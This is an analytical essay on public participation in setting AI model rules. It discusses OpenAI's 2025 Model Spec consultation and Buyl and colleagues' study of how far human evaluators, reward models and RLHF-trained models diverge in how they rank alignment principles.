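Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions. They also observe that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. A right to vote on a model's answers, a seat on a company's board and a public law on AI are different proposals, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

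Experience so far gives both sides some support. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that experiments funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining opinions on polarising issues. It finds little sign that AI companies have meaningfully adopted such methods. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises earlier participatory projects for taking people's input but giving them no power over the final model.

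### OpenAI's consultation on its rules

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a consultation on the Model Spec. About 1,000 people who could read English took part, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

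OpenAI then asked another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. Participants never read the Model Spec, so the figure measures agreement between their preferences and one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation and may have raised the agreement.

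An average can also hide a minority that persistently disagrees. An 80% average could mean that every participant agreed with the model on 80% of rankings, or that three quarters agreed on 95% and the rest on only 35%. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. That is a sensible way to find uncontroversial improvements, but it postpones the questions on which legitimacy is hardest to establish.

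OpenAI used the responses to draft changes, partly with an automated system and partly by having a researcher read them. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. Internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of large-scale, individually targeted persuasion. It deferred their request to allow erotica for consenting adults.

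Christiano argues that a court may overrule a democratic assembly if it reliably strikes down laws that violate public equality and reliably lets other laws stand. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content can reasonably be defended by the same test, because mass manipulation could undermine other people's equal standing in politics. Participants judged individual answers, so they had little opportunity to consider that risk. The decision on erotica is harder to defend as a protection of equality, though a company may have other good reasons for delay, such as keeping the material away from children.

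Later events showed how little the participants' preference settled. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the plan, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The feature had run into technical problems, including difficulty removing references to incest, and the company was prioritizing business tools and revenue. Participants had no part in either decision, though OpenAI's reasons for retreating may have been good. OpenAI also had a financial interest in the outcome, which a court reviewing a law usually doesn't.

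OpenAI's consultation gave the company advice, but the company kept the authority to decide, and it is fairly open about this. It describes the consultation as an early experiment and lists legitimacy among its limitations, since people may find a heavily automated process hard to understand. In a 2026 article, OpenAI explained that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It also acknowledged that models often deal with questions that have no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on.

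### Who applies the principles

Even if a company let the public write its rules, someone would still have to apply them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles don't determine what to do in particular cases. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues tried to measure the room this leaves for judgement, which they call alignment discretion and compare with the discretion of judges. In one example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. Three reasonable principles for the reply are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce patients' anxiety. A list of possible illnesses that includes a brain tumour may be accurate but frightening, so an evaluator who prefers or rejects it is also ranking the principles.

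Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and asked GPT-4o which of two answers better followed each one, or whether neither did. They applied this to pairs of answers in two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. Each pair fell into one of three categories:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
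- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed on an answer, the human evaluators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU's general preference data. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and compare current practice to a kangaroo court.

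That is too harsh, because neither dataset's evaluators were given this list of principles, so they can't have defied it. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an evaluator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this mostly shows that it agreed with its own earlier judgements. Still, the results show that a published list of principles would be a poor guide to how these people judged answers.

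When principles conflict, evaluators' choices also show which ones they prioritize. If they usually choose the answer that avoids racism over the one that protects free speech, they give more weight to avoiding racism. In Anthropic's data, evaluators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, partly because the project had asked them to focus on harm.

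Buyl and colleagues then checked whether models had the same priorities as the human evaluators. They measured the share of pairs of principles that a model and the evaluators ranked in opposite orders. Identical priorities score 0%, and a random order would average 50%.

| System | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral reward model | 21% | 16% |
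| Llama-3 before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 44% | 48% |

The reward models learned the evaluators' priorities fairly well, but training with those reward models didn't bring the language models any closer to those priorities, as the small increases after RLHF are within the margin of error. One weakness of the test is that it asked each language model which of two answers was better, and a model's choices as a judge may differ from what it writes to users. Ali and colleagues, however, found that evaluators' ratings affected the answers their models wrote. A company that wants to claim a public mandate for its chatbot would therefore need to test the finished model's answers, since a fair vote on the principles or the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the result.
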